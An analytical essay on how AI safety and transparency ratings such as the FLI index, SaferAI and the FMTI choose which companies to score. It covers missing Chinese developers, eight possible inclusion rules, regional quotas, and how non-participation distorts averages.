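For the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to write reports. Seven agreed, half as many as the year before. The researchers then chose six more to score without the companies' help: Anthropic and xAI for the strength of their models, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. The other ten have no score, including Z.ai, which never replied, and Baidu and 01.AI, which declined. One company argued that this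 kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. That is hard to accept, because three such businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) got the highest scores.

| Rating | Companies scored | Chinese companies scored | How a company stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 9 | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Has no leading model on the selection date |
| SaferAI | 12 | None | Publishes no framework |
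| FMTI | 13 | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Declines, and hopes the researchers don't score it anyway |

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in all three ratings. All five are American-owned, so readers can't compare the three ratings for any Chinese or European developer.

### What silence does to the average

A company with no framework would score 0% on SaferAI's scale, and adding the missing companies on that basis changes the picture a good deal:

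| Companies included | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that published a framework | 12 | 19% | 18% |
| Plus the six that promised one and didn't publish it | 18 | 13% | 13.5% |
| Plus Alibaba and DeepSeek | 20 | 11% | 10.5% |

Cohere came last with 8%, but it would rank ahead of eight companies on the longest of these lists. A developer with a weak draft framework can conclude from Cohere's last place that it would do better to publish nothing.

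In SaferAI's defence, it set out to judge published frameworks, and the eight missing companies had none. Scoring them zero could also mislead, because a company may take precautions without writing them down. Stelling and colleagues name the eight, but in a footnote. Listing them in the results table with "no framework published" in place of a score would show which companies had kept the promise.

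The Future of Life Institute grades companies even if they have not published a safety framework. In its safety-frameworks domain, Mistral and DeepSeek got an F, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, which has published a framework, got a D. Including companies without frameworks means they can't avoid a grade by staying silent, but publishing one earned xAI a grade only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

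The FMTI shows the effect of relying on volunteers. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that the researchers added averaged 25. If Wan and colleagues had scored only the volunteers, they would have published an average of 54 instead of 41. Some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from new information in the reports. If the ten unscored companies resembled the six that the researchers added, the average for all 23 would be about 34, though that is a guess, since Microsoft, for example, may well disclose more than Midjourney does.

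### Chinese developers missing from FLI's index

FLI rates three Chinese companies, and at least five others have some claim to a place: Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

Moonshot has the strongest case for inclusion based on capability. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking. K3 also came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work that uses thousands of files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). FLI's index, also published in July, did not include Moonshot.

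The table compares Moonshot and MiniMax with the three Chinese companies that FLI does rate. The Arena places come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The June index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The October scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed its index between the two dates, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

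| Developer | In FLI's index | Arena, 16–22 November | Index score, June | Index score, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | No | 22nd | 43 | 46 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 26th | – | – |
| Z.ai | Yes | 30th | 51 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | – | 44 | 32 |
| MiniMax | No | – | 44 | – |

In June, Moonshot was a point behind DeepSeek, so FLI's choice was easy enough to defend. By October, Moonshot was 14 points ahead of both DeepSeek and Z.ai. MiniMax had the same score as DeepSeek in June, and apart from DeepSeek's longer record, it is hard to see why the index should include DeepSeek but not MiniMax. The selection date also matters. Less than three weeks after it, at the end of April, Artificial Analysis (2026) was already comparing DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and another Chinese model, MiMo V2.5 Pro.

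The main reason to include ByteDance is how widely its products are used. Its Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). It also makes Seedance, a family of video models that ranked sixth and seventh on Arena's video list in 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三* (李, 2026) cites a source close to ByteDance's cloud business who said that half of Seedance's revenue now comes from outside China. A rater that looks only at text models will miss Seedance, even though realistic fake video is an obvious safety concern.

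Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, has over 10 million daily users, compared with 8 million for ByteDance's equivalent. Tencent's Hy4 model also appears on Arena's lists for agents and front-end coding. Baidu has the weakest claim to inclusion of the five. A headline carried by DoNews' *豆包工作上线三个月，DAU 已突破 800万* (2026) mentions its new ERNIE 5.5 model, but a launch shows only that a company is active.

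If FLI could add only one company, Moonshot would be the natural choice under FLI's own capability rule, followed by ByteDance because of its reach. SemiAnalysis was able to count safety disclosures at all five companies, so a lack of material does not justify leaving them out.

### Eight possible rules

The next table applies eight rules to FLI's current list. Some entries are guesses because companies don't publish the figures needed to check them. The rule based on willingness to take part adds companies that volunteered for the FMTI and drops those that didn't answer FLI's survey.

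| Rule | Whom it might add | Whom it might drop | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Moonshot, perhaps MiniMax | Mistral, DeepSeek | Keep its best model for internal use |
| Computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, ByteDance | Developers that train efficiently | Keep its training figures secret |
| Users | ByteDance, Tencent | Mistral, Z.ai | Publish no figures, or split them between products |
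| Downloads | Moonshot, Nvidia, IBM | Anthropic | Keep its weights private |
| Revenue | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tencent | Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Bundle AI with other products |
| Region | Naver, G42 | Nobody, unless the list has a fixed length | Move its headquarters |
| Willingness to take part | IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer, Amazon | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Ignore the invitation |
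| Published framework | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Publish nothing |

The last two criteria are the easiest to avoid, and they exclude the companies that a safety rater should probably worry about most. Capability fits the purpose of a safety index better because a more capable model can usually do more harm, but capability is difficult to measure.

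Arena is a questionable guide, since, as IT之家 points out, its votes reflect what users like and don't directly test ability. In the November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions older. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Arena uses Elo scores, which come from chess, and a lead of *d* points means that voters should prefer the leading model with a probability of

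*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the list with 1,527 points, and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488. A 39-point gap means voters would prefer Google's model to Kimi K3 only about 56% of the time. Google also held the first three places, so a few companies can fill a top ten that counts models. FLI doesn't make clear whether its top ten counted models or companies.

If a rater chooses developers by their scores on a benchmark index, a revision to the index can change who qualifies. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, which 杨 attributes to the greater weight on private questions and agent tasks. A rater that admitted every company within five points of the leader would have included the maker of the best open-weight model under the old version and excluded it under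 the new one. A total score can also hide a model's strengths in particular areas. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored low overall but got 28% on a hard coding test, ahead of both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A rater concerned with severe risks would do better to choose companies by their models' results on tests of dangerous abilities.

Outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company used, so it is hard to apply as a criterion, even though it sounds more objective. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for their final training runs. The developers thought to use the most were the most secretive about it.

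User numbers depend heavily on what the rater counts. DeepSeek's agent platform had 1.54 million daily users in early November, less than 1% of Doubao's total, but they used 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 60 million each (Zhang, 2026, *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*). Doubao's figure is also ambiguous because the app offers models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek as well (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*). A September headline linked from 吕's article reports that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 20 weeks in a row. It refers to OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between many companies' models, so it probably reflects the choices of programmers looking for low prices more than those of the general public.

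Revenue figures need similar care. Yicai Global puts WorkBuddy's annualised revenue at more than $500 million, but Tencent calculated that figure from a single week of sales.

Combining inclusion rules makes them harder to avoid. A rater could include any company that passes a threshold for either usage or dangerous abilities, whether or not the company cooperates. To stay out, a company would need both weak models and few customers, which no serious developer wants. Such a rule would probably add Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent to FLI's list.

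Rating more developers takes more work. FLI's nine companies and 37 indicators make 333 entries for its staff to fill in, and three more companies would add 111. AI agents could do some of the first search, as they did for the FMTI. For each company, they found information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that the researchers had found on 8. A rater short of money could also start by assessing the added companies on fewer indicators, perhaps the six on risk assessment.

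### Whether regional quotas help

Reviewers can grade companies the same way even if a quota helps determine which ones are included. Mistral's 0.33 is therefore as comparable with Anthropic's 2.66 as it would be if Mistral had qualified on capability alone. The scores can mislead readers, though, if they take one company to represent all the developers on its continent.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) contrasts Europe's leadership in AI regulation with the last place of its top AI company. The contrast is a fair criticism of Mistral but weak evidence about European developers in general. The five American-owned companies in the index range from 0.65 to 2.66, so if FLI had included only one of them, American AI would have looked like a failure or a relative success depending on whether it chose xAI or Anthropic. Three Chinese companies fill Asia's quota, which creates a similar problem.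 SaferAI gave South Korea's Naver 10% and the United Arab Emirates' G42 24%, so Chinese results are not a reliable guide to the rest of Asia.

Quotas make averages harder to compare over time. FLI's companies average 1.27 with Mistral and 1.39 without it, so part of the fall from the previous edition's average comes from adding Mistral. FLI can avoid this by also reporting the average for the eight companies in both editions. Its conclusion that inadequate safety is a global problem also depends on the quota, since Mistral is the European company that received an F.

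Still, the quota has been useful. FLI chose its companies in April, and when Mistral released Large 4 in October, a model that does very well on cyber tests, buyers already had a safety grade for the company. One good outcome doesn't prove that the quota is a good rule, but adding a company from an otherwise missing region has little downside if the rater labels it as a regional choice and doesn't draw conclusions about the region from it.

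### When a company should leave

FLI kept DeepSeek for only "one additional iteration", so the company could disappear from the next index. Without DeepSeek, the average in the latest index would have been 1.38 instead of 1.27, and two companies would have failed instead of three, even though no developer had become safer. Readers would also lose track of whether DeepSeek had improved.

A company's place in the index shouldn't depend on whether its newest model came out a week before or after the selection date. A rater could remove a company only after it had missed the thresholds for both ability and use in two consecutive editions. The rater could also check again for important new models just before it stops collecting evidence. In 2026 that check, in early June, would have found DeepSeek's V4 but not Kimi K3, which came out in July.

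The rater should publish a list of the companies it considered but left out, with the reason for each. A buyer would draw very different conclusions about a company that fell below the capability threshold and one that declined to take part.
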